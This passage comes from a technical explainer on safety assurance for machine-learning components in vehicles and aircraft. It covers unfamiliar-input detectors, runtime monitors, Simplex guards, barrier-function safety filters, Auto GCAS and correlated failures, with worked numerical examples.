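The team fitted a curve to each property's values in the training images and set cut-offs where training data became scarce. They then covered the lens with three layers of clear tape to imitate damage. The edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape on and at or above 0.1 without it. The other three properties barely changed, so a detector that used only those would have missed the problem.

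Separate cut-offs can also miss unusual combinations. The **Mahalanobis distance** avoids this by taking correlations between properties into account. For two properties that lie z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages, with correlation r, the squared distance is

D² = (z₁² − 2rz₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − r²).

Suppose brighter training images usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both brightness and edge count has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6 from the training mean. An equally bright image with an edge count 1.5 standard deviations below average has a distance of 4.7. Neither its brightness nor its edge count is unusual alone, but few training images are that bright with so few edges.

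**Checks on the model's own behaviour** look at the numbers inside the network. *Outside the Box* (2019) describes a simple method:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the value of each neuron in a chosen layer.
2. Store the smallest and largest value for each neuron. Together, these ranges form a "box".
3. During operation, flag any input that gives at least one neuron a value outside its range.

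A single box may contain large areas with no training data. Suppose two neurons had values near (1, 9) for some training images and near (9, 1) for the rest. The box would accept (5, 5), which resembles neither group. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes how to fix this by sorting the training values into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

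In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor of each kind on the same runway detector. Their written boundary required clear daylight, distinctive markings, a fully visible runway and an aircraft inside the approach cone of only one runway. The cone extended from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, with a descent angle between 2.2° and 3.8° and up to 4° of deviation to either side. It also limited how far the aircraft could roll, pitch and turn.

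The images came from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches. Of its 12,212 synthetic training images, 7,868 (64%) lay inside the cone, and the team discarded the rest. They trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways to check it during development. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of another 79 runways, including some from outside the cone.

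The direct check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the cone. It could not check the weather because the dataset had no weather records. The unfamiliar-input detector used the same four image properties as the DLR system, with a separate cut-off for each. The third monitor drew boxes around clusters of values from the network's last layer before its output. It used only detections that had been correct in training.

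A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of the total area they covered. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway or marked anything else as one. By this strict standard, the network failed on 20.2% of the test images.

Dario and colleagues evaluated the monitors with three measures, each a proportion of all images:

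- **Safety gain** is the proportion that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected.
- **Residual hazard** is the proportion that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted.
- **Availability cost** is the proportion that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

The last column below follows from these three. It gives the network's failure rate on the images that the monitors accepted.

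| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Failure rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Direct check | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box monitor | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Direct check and box monitor | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

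Together, the three monitors almost halved the residual hazard, but largely because they rejected so many images (41% of the test set). Rejecting the same number at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, not much less than the 9.7% they achieved. The box monitor did best relative to random rejection, with about twice the safety gain.

The direct check did poorly because the cone hardly separated easy images from hard ones. The network failed on about 22% of the images outside the cone and just under 20% of those inside. The DLR limits made a much larger difference. A boundary reduces the component's failure rate only if the component performs worse outside it, so developers have to test both sides.

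Dario and colleagues also altered every test image in five ways, each at three strengths. The alterations did not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the direct check could not detect them. The table shows five of the fifteen cases.

| Change | Network failures | Residual hazard, unfamiliar-input detector | Availability cost, unfamiliar-input detector | Residual hazard, box monitor | Availability cost, box monitor |
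|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

The unfamiliar-input detector left no residual hazard under noise because it rejected almost every noisy image, including the 68% that the network handled correctly at the mildest setting. Dario and colleagues accept this loss because such conditions are rare. But the detector rejected only 19% of images with medium frosted blur, the same proportion as for unaltered images, although the blur nearly doubled the network's failure rate.

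The box monitor caught few of the extra failures. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor relies on the network's internal values, which the same noise disturbs. It also checks only the values behind the network's detections, so it may have nothing to check when the network fails to detect the runway. They recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before the box monitor checks the rest, but conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

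### What undetected exits cost

The reduction in risk depends on how often the detector notices that the system has left its boundary. Suppose a landing system is outside its boundary on 1% of approaches, and its detector catches 95% of these exits and hands control to a fallback. The chance of failure on an approach is 10⁻⁵ inside the boundary, 0.1 outside it if the detector misses the exit, and 10⁻⁴ under the fallback.

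| Situation | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outside, detected | 0.01 × 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.10 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Outside, undetected | 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 | 5.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Without the detector, the total failure probability would be about 10⁻³, or 17 times higher. With it, undetected exits occur on only one approach in 2,000 but still cause 82% of the failures. Making the network ten times more reliable inside its boundary would reduce the total by only 15%. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would cut it by two thirds, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

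False alarms also add risk, because in this example the fallback is less reliable than the network is inside its boundary. If the detector wrongly hands over to the fallback on one in five approaches inside the boundary, the total rises to 7.9 × 10⁻⁵.

The calculation also assumes that the network is equally likely to fail whether or not the detector catches the exit. A condition that causes the detector to miss an exit may also be especially hard for the network. If the network failed on half of the undetected exits instead of a tenth, the total would be 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

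By the zero-failure formula, detecting 59 exits in a row demonstrates a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, provided those exits are a random sample of the ones that will occur in service. Testers can easily arrange flights that are too high or too fast, but their tests will leave out any kind of exit they haven't thought of.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The main objection to operating boundaries is that the specification may omit the conditions that matter most. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) notes that a specification can leave out real-world attributes, and that developers then need an extra assumption about them. If developers allow whatever the specification omits, the system will keep operating through a hazard that nobody foresaw. They could forbid it instead, but a system cannot enforce a ban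 on conditions it does not measure.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, would derive the boundary from records of acceptable operation instead of relying on experts to write it. Each record becomes a point in a space whose dimensions are measurements such as height and speed. A new condition x gets a score αᵢ(x) for its closeness to each recorded point, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 further away. The scores combine as

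α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))(1 − α₃(x))…,

and the system is inside its boundary if α(x) reaches a set threshold. This can exclude combinations that separate ranges would allow. If the records contain slow flights near the ground and fast flights higher up, a fast flight near the ground will score poorly even though its speed and height are each familiar.

People still choose the measurements, however, so if nobody recorded whether the runway was wet, a wet approach can have the same score as a dry one. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead trains a monitor to predict from a series of observations when the system is about to leave its boundary. Christensen and colleagues avoid neural-network detectors because these would need their own safety evidence and operating boundary.

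Unfamiliar-input detectors address part of the objection, because they can react to a taped lens even if the written boundary doesn't cover tape. But the DLR team's detector also depends on a list, made up of four image properties the team chose after interviewing experts. A taxiway with new markings that resemble a runway's could look normal by all four measures. The box monitor doesn't need a list, but it caught few of the failures that the altered images caused.

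Even a foreseeable condition can cause trouble if the system fails to recognise it or responds incorrectly. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, and some passed ramp-closure signs on the way in (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by adding a freeway restriction to the company's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 US operating areas, then stopped it nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and, separately, over failures to stay stopped for police hand signals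 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

The freeway ban rules out many roads on which the cars had no trouble. But a car can tell from its map whether a road is a freeway, and the map may not show an overnight lane closure.

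## How does a guard stop an unsafe output from taking effect?

Some failures happen inside the operating boundary. The DLR network still missed 13% of the mannequins when the drone kept to its limits. To contain these failures, engineers place a guard between the component and the machinery it controls, so that a bad command does not reach the brakes or control surfaces. **Runtime assurance** is the combination of untrusted component, guard, switch and trusted fallback.

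The basic design is the **Simplex architecture**, which control engineers developed in the 1990s to test new controllers on running equipment without endangering it. A complex controller, which performs well but has not been proved safe, runs the equipment. A simple, trusted controller takes over before the equipment reaches a state from which the simple controller could not rescue it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues cite the computer scientist Lui Sha's summary of the idea, "using simplicity to control complexity".

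### The parts and what each one does

ASTM, an international standards organisation, sets out the design for drones in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-21, 2021). The last column applies the standard's scheme to the runway example.

| Part | ASTM's name | Job | In a landing system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted inputs | Input Manager | Checks sensor data before the guard or fallback uses it | Compares satellite position with the radio landing beams |
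| Untrusted component | Complex Function | Controls the system in normal operation | Runway network and the guidance that follows it |
| Guard | Safety Monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects who has control | Checks that the aircraft is on a safe approach path |
| Switch | RTA Switch | Passes on one source of commands | Connects the selected source to the autopilot |
| Fallback | Recovery Function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Climbs away from the runway |

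Several times a second, the system goes through the same cycle:

1. The input manager checks the sensor readings. It can compare independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft moves, and reject a position that jumps half a kilometre in a tenth of a second.
2. The component computes a command. It may use data that nobody has verified, such as camera images.
3. The guard compares the aircraft's state with a trigger threshold. In some designs it also examines the component's command.
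4. The switch passes on the component's command if the check succeeds, and the fallback's command if it does not.

The threshold lies far enough inside the real safety limits for the fallback to work. ASTM calls these limits "predefined bounds" and counts any violation of them as a failure of the whole runtime-assurance system.

Every part except the component has to be trustworthy. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the guard, switch and fallback need the same level of development assurance that the component would otherwise have needed for its job. This moves the work of assurance to parts that engineers can understand. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations, Brat and Pai (2023) add that the guard should be simpler than the component, and that whatever makes the component fail should not also disable the guard.

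A developer must also check that every condition in which the component will operate has a guard that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the developer must build it or forbid the component from operating under that condition.

### Why the component can remain a black box

The guard's check uses the machine's position, its motion and perhaps the latest command, but no information about how the component chose that command. An engineer can therefore prove that the guard, switch and fallback keep the machine safe for every command the component could issue, whether it comes from a good network, a faulty one or an attacker.

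The Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots, lets members of the public write control programs and run them on the robots over the internet. Checking every program beforehand would take the staff far too long, so a safety filter alters any commands that would make robots collide. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the laboratory and two practical benefits of guarding a component this way. The guard gets no harder to verify when the component becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to verify it again when they change the component.

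A guard partly solves the retraining problem described in earlier sections. Under Littlewood's rule, a retrained network loses the credit for its earlier failure-free running, but a proof about the guard remains valid. A stated aim of ASTM's 2021 edition is to let developers upgrade the component after certification with few changes to the approval.

A guard protects only against hazards for which someone has defined a threshold. A guard that stops a car from hitting obstacles will not stop it from driving the wrong way up an empty road. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) accept the same limit in *Bridging the Gap*, where the guard on a neural-network flight controller covers only the hazards that its constraints exclude.

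A poor component is a problem even if the guard catches every dangerous command, because the machine will keep abandoning its task. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the component rather than replace it. They also advise against using runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can verify the component completely. A guard adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for attackers.

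### Acting while the fallback can still work

A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can save it. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate two sets of states:

- The **allowed set** contains every state that breaks no safety rule at this moment. The car is in it until it touches the wall.
- The **recoverable set** contains the states from which the fallback can keep the system in the allowed set from then on. The car left it some distance back.

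Above all, runtime assurance requires the guard to hand over control while the system is still in the recoverable set, because waiting until a rule is broken is too late.

For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and braking strength b, the recoverable set consists of all states in which

v²/(2b) ≤ d.

The set depends on both the fallback and the vehicle, so worn brakes make it smaller. A car's fallback can end safely with the car stopped, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback might end with the aircraft circling over safe ground.

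Engineers have two ways to test whether a state is recoverable. For simple systems, they work out the boundary of the set in advance, as in the formula above, and the guard only has to evaluate the formula. For complex systems this may be impossible, or may produce a set so cautious that the component can hardly operate. The guard then runs a short simulation in every cycle:

1. Calculate the state that the system would reach if it carried out the component's next command.
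2. Simulate the fallback from that state.
3. Accept the command if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends somewhere the system can safely remain, such as parked or circling.
4. Otherwise, reject the command and start the fallback immediately.

Rejecting a command in step 4 is safe because the guard has already checked the fallback's path from the present state. It did this in the previous cycle, before accepting the command that led to this state. The simulation adapts easily to moving obstacles, but small prediction errors grow as the simulated path gets longer.

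### A braking guard in numbers

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the guard's fallback is to brake at 6 m/s². Half a second passes between the sensor reading and the start of braking. ASTM's 2017 edition divided this kind of delay into the time to process the sensor data, the time for the guard to decide and the time for the fallback to start. The guard checks only every 0.1 seconds, so the car may have crossed the braking threshold just after the last check.

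With a delay of δ and a checking interval of τ, the distance at which the guard must trigger is

d = v(δ + τ) + v²/(2b).

| | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Slippery road, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled during the delay | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Braking distance | 33.3 m | 66.7 m |
| Stopping distance | 43.3 m | 76.7 m |
| Allowance for the checking interval | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Trigger distance | 45.3 m | 78.7 m |

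If the guard assumes a dry road and the road is slippery, the car still hits the obstacle. In the worst case, the guard detects the danger 43.3 metres from the obstacle and the brakes take hold at 33.3 metres. If the car can slow at only 3 m/s², it is still travelling at about 14 m/s (50 km/h) when it hits the obstacle. The guard's program has no bug, the switch works and the brakes respond on time, so the only mistake is the value the designers entered for grip.

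The formula also assumes that the car holds its speed until it brakes, but a black-box component might accelerate. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² for the whole 0.6 seconds, the car covers 12.5 metres, reaches 21.8 m/s and then needs another 39.6 metres to stop, so the trigger distance on a dry road rises from 45 to 52 metres. A guard that works with any component has to allow for the worst command the component could give before the fallback takes over.

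The designers could assume 3 m/s² everywhere, but then the guard would interrupt the component 33 metres too early on every dry road. They could instead vary the value with the weather and road type, as in the micro-ODDs described earlier. If the sensors detect obstacles only up to 60 metres away, the guard also has to hold the car to about 17 m/s on a slippery road, because the car could not stop in time from a higher speed.

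### Changing a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex guard either leaves a command unchanged or replaces it completely. In a car, the guard could go from no intervention straight to full braking, which is unpleasant for passengers and hard on the equipment. If the system stays near the switching threshold, control may also switch repeatedly between the component and the fallback, which is called chattering.

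A **safety filter** makes the smallest change that keeps the system recoverable. In every cycle it finds the command u that solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all u in U,

subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) · u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
- u_des is the command that the component has issued, and u is the command that the filter sends on.
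- U is the set of commands that the machine can physically carry out.
- ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared difference between the two commands. Minimising it keeps the intervention as small as possible.
- h(x) is the **barrier function**. It is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at its edge and negative outside.
- L_f h(x) is the rate at which h would change under a command of zero.
- L_g h(x) is the change in that rate for each unit of command. With the previous term, it gives the rate at which h will actually change under the command u.
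- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It sets how quickly h may fall.

The line with the "≥" sign is the **barrier constraint**. It allows h to fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, and more slowly as h shrinks. At the edge, h cannot fall at all, so the system cannot cross.

For the car, a suitable barrier function is the distance left over after full braking, h = d − v²/(2b). The distance d shrinks at a rate of v, and the command u is the car's acceleration, so h changes at a rate of −v − vu/b. If α simply multiplies h by a constant k, the constraint becomes

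u ≤ −b + kbh/v.

The table gives the highest acceleration the filter permits at 20 m/s when b is 6 m/s². It ignores delay to keep the arithmetic short.

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance h | Limit with k = 0.5 per second | Limit with k = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 46.7 m | +1.0 m/s² | +22 m/s² |
| 60 m | 26.7 m | −2.0 m/s² | +10 m/s² |
| 45 m | 11.7 m | −4.3 m/s² | +1.0 m/s² |
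| 33.3 m | 0 m | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

Suppose the component commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 60 metres. With k = 0.5, the filter changes this to gentle braking at 2 m/s². If the component is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter passes the command through unchanged. With k = 2, the filter does nothing until the car is about 45 metres away, and then brakes much more sharply. Both settings prevent a collision, so the designer chooses k based on how early and how gently the filter should intervene.

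Designers can allow for uncertain grip or wind by adding a disturbance term and requiring the constraint to hold for every disturbance within stated limits. The guarantee then holds only within those limits.

The hardest part is to find a barrier function for which a permissible command always exists. In the car example, full braking always satisfies the constraint while h is positive or zero. With several constraints, such as keeping a safe distance from both a car ahead and another close behind, it may be possible to satisfy each one alone but not all of them together. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore require evidence that the filter can satisfy all its constraints together. They also require evidence for the delays and for the models of the vehicle and its disturbances. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller ready in case the filter finds no solution.

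Switching needs less computation than filtering, and its logic is easier to verify. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle accelerating towards a wall, both methods let the vehicle operate in nearly the same range of states, though the filters were slightly more cautious. The methods differed mainly in how smoothly they intervened.

### What NASA proved about the Simplex design

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the Simplex design in general. Their theorem treats the component as a black box and reduces the safety of the whole system to three conditions. Let S be the safety rule, such as "stay more than 20 metres from the drone ahead". Let M be the guard's test for leaving the component in control, G a condition under which the fallback is sure to work,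 and τ the longest time between checks. An engineer has to prove that:

1. At the start, S is true, and so is either M or G.
2. While the component runs under the guard, S remains true, and G is true whenever M is false.
3. Starting from any state in which G is true, the fallback keeps S true for as long as it runs.

If all three conditions hold, S is always true. Most of the work is in showing that condition 2 holds, because it has to cover anything the component might do between two checks.

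One of their examples is a drone following another in a straight line. Both fly at speeds between V_min and V_max, and the fallback slows the follower to V_min at a rate of A. In the worst case, the follower is at top speed and the leader at its slowest, so the gap closes at V = V_max − V_min. The follower loses up to Vτ before the next check and another V²/(2A) while it slows down. To keep a minimum spacing of D, the guard must switch before the gap falls below

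D + Vτ + V²/(2A).

If D is 20 metres, V is 10 m/s, A is 5 m/s² and τ is half a second, the threshold is 35 metres. The formula printed in the paper gives 29.4 metres, and its result gets smaller as checks become less frequent, when it should get larger. The error is probably in the typesetting rather than the proof, but an engineer who copied the printed formula into a guard would get an unsafe threshold. Even when a design has been verified, someone still needs to check that the software uses the formula from the proof.

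Another example is a fixed-wing drone that must stay inside a circular airspace. The component may fly it anywhere within a smaller inner circle. Outside that circle, the fallback turns the drone until it points at the centre, then flies it straight back. At top speed V, the drone can travel Vτ beyond the inner circle in the time τ between checks, and the turn can carry it at most another 2R outward, where R is its turning radius. The ring between the two circles therefore has to be Vτ + 2R wide. At 30 m/s, with one check a second and a turning radius of 100 metres, the ring is 230 metres wide.

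The proof applies to a mathematical model and assumes that the component cannot exceed the stated speeds, that the guard receives correct measurements at least every τ seconds, and that the fallback moves the aircraft as the equations describe. In the model, the fallback takes effect as soon as a check fails, so designers have to account for any further delay themselves. Slagel and colleagues do not cover the difficulties of putting such a system into service. They show that the architecture is sound if its assumptions hold, and they state those assumptions so that engineers can test them.

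### A fighter aircraft and a taxiing network

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

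Auto GCAS is a Simplex guard that simulates its fallback. It continually predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path, with a safety buffer, would meet the ground, Auto GCAS starts the manoeuvre. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to level followed by a 5 g pull-up, which engineers could verify in advance.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. To learn when an intervention would annoy pilots, researchers in 1995 had them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at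 which it could succeed. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

The untrusted component in an F-16 is the human pilot, so this rescue is evidence that the guard architecture works, but not that it works with learned controllers. The recovery calculation would be the same if a neural network were flying, but the 1.5-second margin might differ because it is based on when alert human pilots pull up. A network that habitually pulled up later than human pilots do would trigger the guard more often.

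Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the design applied to a learned component, a neural network that guides an aircraft as it taxis. The researchers surrounded the network with several different monitors and used formal methods to check a model of the architecture. Collins Aerospace reports that when they simulated a defect in the network, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The company concludes in its slides that any surprises left in the network cannot affect safety, but this is true only of surprises that the monitors detect in time. A test with a planted defect shows that the guard can work, but not what proportion of real failures it would catch.

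### Keeping the guard's computer separate

The software around a neural network can also endanger the guard. This software usually runs on a large operating system such as Linux, with many outside libraries, unpredictable timing and often an internet connection. If the guard shares that system, a crash or an intruder could disable both the network and the guard. **Partitioning** gives each its own processors, memory and devices.

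Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, used a hypervisor, a small program that runs separate operating systems side by side, to split a single chip into two partitions. The neural network ran in one partition. The guard, the fallback and the motor connections were in the other, so the network could send a command only as a message to the guard's partition. Three of the researchers have a financial interest in the company that sells the hypervisor.

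Their first machine was a pendulum that balances upright on a rotating arm. A small neural network kept it balanced, with a conventional controller as the fallback. For each state x, made up of two angles and their speeds, the guard calculated

xᵀPx,

where P is a table of weights. The result is zero when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback can recover it, according to a cautious estimate. The fallback took over when the value reached 1 and kept control until it fell below 0.1. The wide gap between these two thresholds prevents chattering. When a strong push led the network towards losing its balance, the guard switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum and then gave control back.

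The system had to produce a new command every 4 milliseconds. In 10,000 measurements, the trip to the network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest only just met the deadline. By the rule of three, seeing no late replies in 10,000 measurements is still consistent with a rate of up to three in 10,000, or about one every 13 seconds. The design can tolerate occasional late replies because the guard also checks that each message is new and can switch to the fallback if it is not.

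The pendulum's guard has a gap that the NASA proof would have exposed. It checks the pendulum's current state but doesn't predict where the next command will take it, so a single bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. The guard is therefore supported by test evidence but no longer guaranteed to work for every possible command.

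Their second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a 20-metre course through corridors. Its guard used only a laser scanner, which measures distance directly and needs no learned component to interpret the scene. The guard reduced each scan to three distances, straight ahead and at 45 degrees to either side. As an obstacle came closer, it limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. The guard thus combined both approaches, limiting the command in the outer zones and overriding it in the innermost one.

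The researchers tested the guard in three ways:

- They drove the rover towards a wall or obstacle at close to its top speed of 3 m/s. The guard slowed it in stages and stopped it before it hit anything.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The guard ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.
- They simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands through its internet connection. The rover weaved more than usual, and the guard repeatedly limited its speed, but it finished the course without an emergency stop.

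The researchers simulated the attack using a setting they had built in for that purpose. The simulation therefore tested whether the guard could handle bad commands, but not whether a real intruder could break out of the network's partition.

The rover's guard also depended on the network more than it appears. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and large safety zones at the sides would have caused constant false stops, so the researchers made them smaller. They considered this acceptable because the network's design limits its commands to 1 m/s. But the simulated attack removed that limit, and the full-speed tests covered only obstacles straight ahead. To protect against any command, the guard would need side zones large enough for the rover's top speed, or it would have to enforce the 1 m/s limit itself.

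## How much reliability does a guard add?

Suppose the runway network makes a dangerous mistake on one approach in 10,000, and its guard also fails on one approach in 10,000. An accident requires both to fail, so it is tempting to multiply the two figures and expect one accident in 100 million approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same sum and call it simplistic, because it assumes that the two fail independently. The general rule is

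P(both fail) = P(component fails) × P(guard fails, given that the component has failed).

A guard can work on almost every approach and still fail on many of the few where it is needed, so its average failure rate over all approaches is a poor estimate of the last term.

### How a small correlation spoils the sum

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint probability in a form that separates out the effect of dependence. If the component fails with probability p₁ and the guard with probability p₂, then

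P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently. If their failure rates are equal, it is 1 when they always fail together. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ for each, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both fail | Compared with the simple product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | the same |
| 0.0001 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 times |
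| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 times |
| 0.01 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ | about 100 times |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |

When the two rates are equal and small, ρ nearly equals the share of the component's failures that the guard misses. Even a correlation of 0.01 means that the guard misses one failure in 100, rather than the one in 10,000 implied by the simple product.

### A century without a joint failure

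Testing will probably not reveal a correlation that small. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each command, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Now suppose the programs share a weakness that raises the rate of joint failures to 10⁻⁷ per hour.

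In 100 years of testing, each program would fail about nine times, but there is a 92% chance that no two would fail together. Engineers who took the lack of joint failures as evidence of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times lower than the true one. By the rule of three, 100 years without a joint failure shows only that the joint rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

Testing the guard only on the component's failures does not save any time. To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, engineers need to see it catch 2,995 failures without a miss. A network that fails once in 10,000 approaches takes about 30 million approaches to produce that many failures. Testing the network and guard together against the resulting target of 10⁻⁷ failures per approach would take the same number. Planting failures or searching for them in a simulator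 is much faster, but those failures may be easier to catch than the ones that occur in service.

### Why separately built systems fail together

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether different versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs each. Butler and Finelli report that a version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two such versions would fail together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were far more common than independence would imply, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Critics disputed the experiment's credibility, but other researchers got the same result in their own experiments.

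The programmers did not need to copy each other for this to happen. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, give one explanation, which is that separate developers make similar mistakes because parts of the problem are hard for everyone. Suppose one approach in 1,000 takes place in thick haze. In haze the network and the guard each fail one time in ten, and one failing has no effect on the other. In clear air neither ever fails. Each then has an average failure rate of 10⁻⁴, but both fail on

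1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁵

of all approaches, which is 1,000 times the simple product. The two systems are independent in any given weather, and the correlation comes entirely from facing the same weather.

Learned components can also share gaps in their training. In San Francisco, a human driver knocked a pedestrian under the wheels of a driverless Cruise taxi, which then dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a scene. Two networks trained by different teams would probably both have lacked it in their training data.

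A **common-cause failure** occurs when one circumstance defeats several parts at once. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a failure can affect the whole chain from sensor to brakes. The paper draws on work on a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. Rain shortens the distance at which a car detects an obstacle and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. A slippery road can disturb the steering and then weaken the emergency stop meant to handle the steering failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds faults in the equipment itself as another cause. For example, if the stored positions of the sensors are slightly wrong, the car misjudges where objects are even though every sensor appears to work.

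A simplified example from Werling and colleagues illustrates how much engineers gain by assuming independence. A car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Adding one to each count of misses and two to the number of trials gives cautious miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

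p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Reaching that estimate by testing the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the assumption replaces 99% of the testing. But suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 is undetectable to both radar and lidar for the same reason. The true failure rate is then about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 encounters includes such a pedestrian.

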